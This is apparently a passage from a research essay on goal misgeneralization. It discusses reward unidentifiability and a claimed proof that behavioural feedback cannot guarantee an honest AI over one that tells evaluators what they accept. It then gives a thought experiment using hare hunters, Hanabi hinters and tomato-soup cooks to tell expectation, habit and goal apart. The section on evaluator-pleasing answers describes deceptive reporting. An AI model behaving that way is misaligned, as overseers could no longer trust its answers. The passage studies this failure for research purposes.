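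A designer needs to find rewards that agree in every situation seen so far but conflict in another. Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh, call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability and regard it as the source of goal misgeneralization. More environments help only if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a reward inferred from experts in two environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third. If the condition fails, some reward fits both experts perfectly but leads to poor behaviour in the third environment.

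Even a complete list of candidates would not guarantee that training produces the right one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. It could learn to report what it believes or to give the answers its evaluators would accept. If the evaluators are always right during training, both behaviours earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system.

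### Three agents with a new partner

Friedl and colleagues define an agent by what it would do under every possible change to its environment, not only by its current policy. On this definition, two hare hunters that behave identically now may be different agents. Changing their partner is one way to test whether they are, and the following thought experiment does this with three agents (own argument).

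The first agent hunts hares, the second gives colour hints in Hanabi, and the third cooks tomato soup. Each has always worked with a partner like itself, but now sees clear evidence that its new partner behaves differently. The hunter's partner goes for the stag round after round. The Hanabi player's partner responds to rank hints and ignores colour hints. The cook's partner fills the pots with onions.

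An agent that acts on an expectation about its partner should change its behaviour to suit a new partner. An agent that acts from habit keeps responding the same way even when the response no longer achieves anything. An agent with a goal may change its actions, but it keeps working towards the same outcome.

The test is informative only if the agent can use the evidence. It needs a memory and practice with varied partners, as Tang and colleagues' adaptive agent had. Otherwise it will behave as before because it never learned to respond to a partner. A researcher could check this by looking for information about the new partner in the network's internal state, as Zhang and colleagues did for partners' skill.

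**The hare hunter.** With the example payoffs, an agent that cares only about its payoff should switch to the stag once it is more than 92% sure of its partner. If it keeps taking hares, it may have a habit or a liking for hares. Suppose it values a hare at *h* extra points. It then hunts the stag only if the partner does so with probability above

$$\frac{11+h}{12}.$$

With *h* = 0.5, the threshold is about 96%, so a slight liking for hares looks just like caution. With *h* above 1, the agent never hunts. A better test uses a partner that is certain to hunt and varies the stag payoff, provided the agent can observe the payoffs. An agent with no special liking for hares switches when the stag pays more than 3. An agent with *h* = 2 switches above 5, and an agent acting purely from habit doesn't respond to the payoff at all.

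If the colour hinter expects partners to understand colours, it should move to rank hints when a new partner ignores them. If it keeps giving colour hints, it may do so out of habit or because it wants to give them. An agent that wants to give colour hints might discard useful cards to recover more information tokens, which a habit would not lead it to do. After Cui and colleagues removed the bonus, their Color Bot kept using colour hints, but its training partner still understood them, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Ordinary self-play agents probably have something closest to a habit, since they never needed to work out who their partner was.

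A cook that prefers tomatoes may still stop adding them to pots full of onions, because the mixture spoils the soup, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that an expectation was responsible. To test for the preference, the researcher has to leave one pot empty and see what the cook puts in it. If it chooses tomatoes, the researcher can then move them and see whether the cook looks for them elsewhere, as it would if it had a goal, or walks to the old place out of habit. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' cooperator added tomatoes mainly to help partners who had started a tomato soup, which looks like a response to the partner rather than a preference of its own.

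No single test separates all three explanations, but the combination does.

| What explains the behaviour | The partner changes | The usual method stops working | The behaviour costs points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Adapts to the new partner | Finds another way to earn points | Stops |
| Habit | Carries on | Repeats the old actions | Carries on at any price |
| Goal | May change its actions but seeks the same outcome | Finds another way to that outcome | Pays up to a limit |

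Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell the last two rows apart. They compare how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized a route and behaved randomly elsewhere. They note that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into this framework, so it would need an extension to cover expectations about a partner.

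### What carries over to learned goals

The analogy is most useful for designing searches and tests. Conventions with equal scores are a good model of goals that perform equally well in training. Pairing a Hanabi agent with an unfamiliar partner can reveal which convention it learned, just as moving the coin in CoinRun can reveal which goal an agent learned. The stag hunt also shows that rerunning the same training may keep missing an alternative that exists.

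The analogy misleads when it suggests that the solutions all differ in the same way, because each case needs a different remedy. Two hare hunters that can respond to evidence need a reason to trust each other. A Hanabi player needs to learn its partner's code, and a CoinRun agent needs training levels where the coin is away from its usual place. A cook that truly prefers tomatoes would keep cooking them after all of these changes, until someone changed the reward it learns from.
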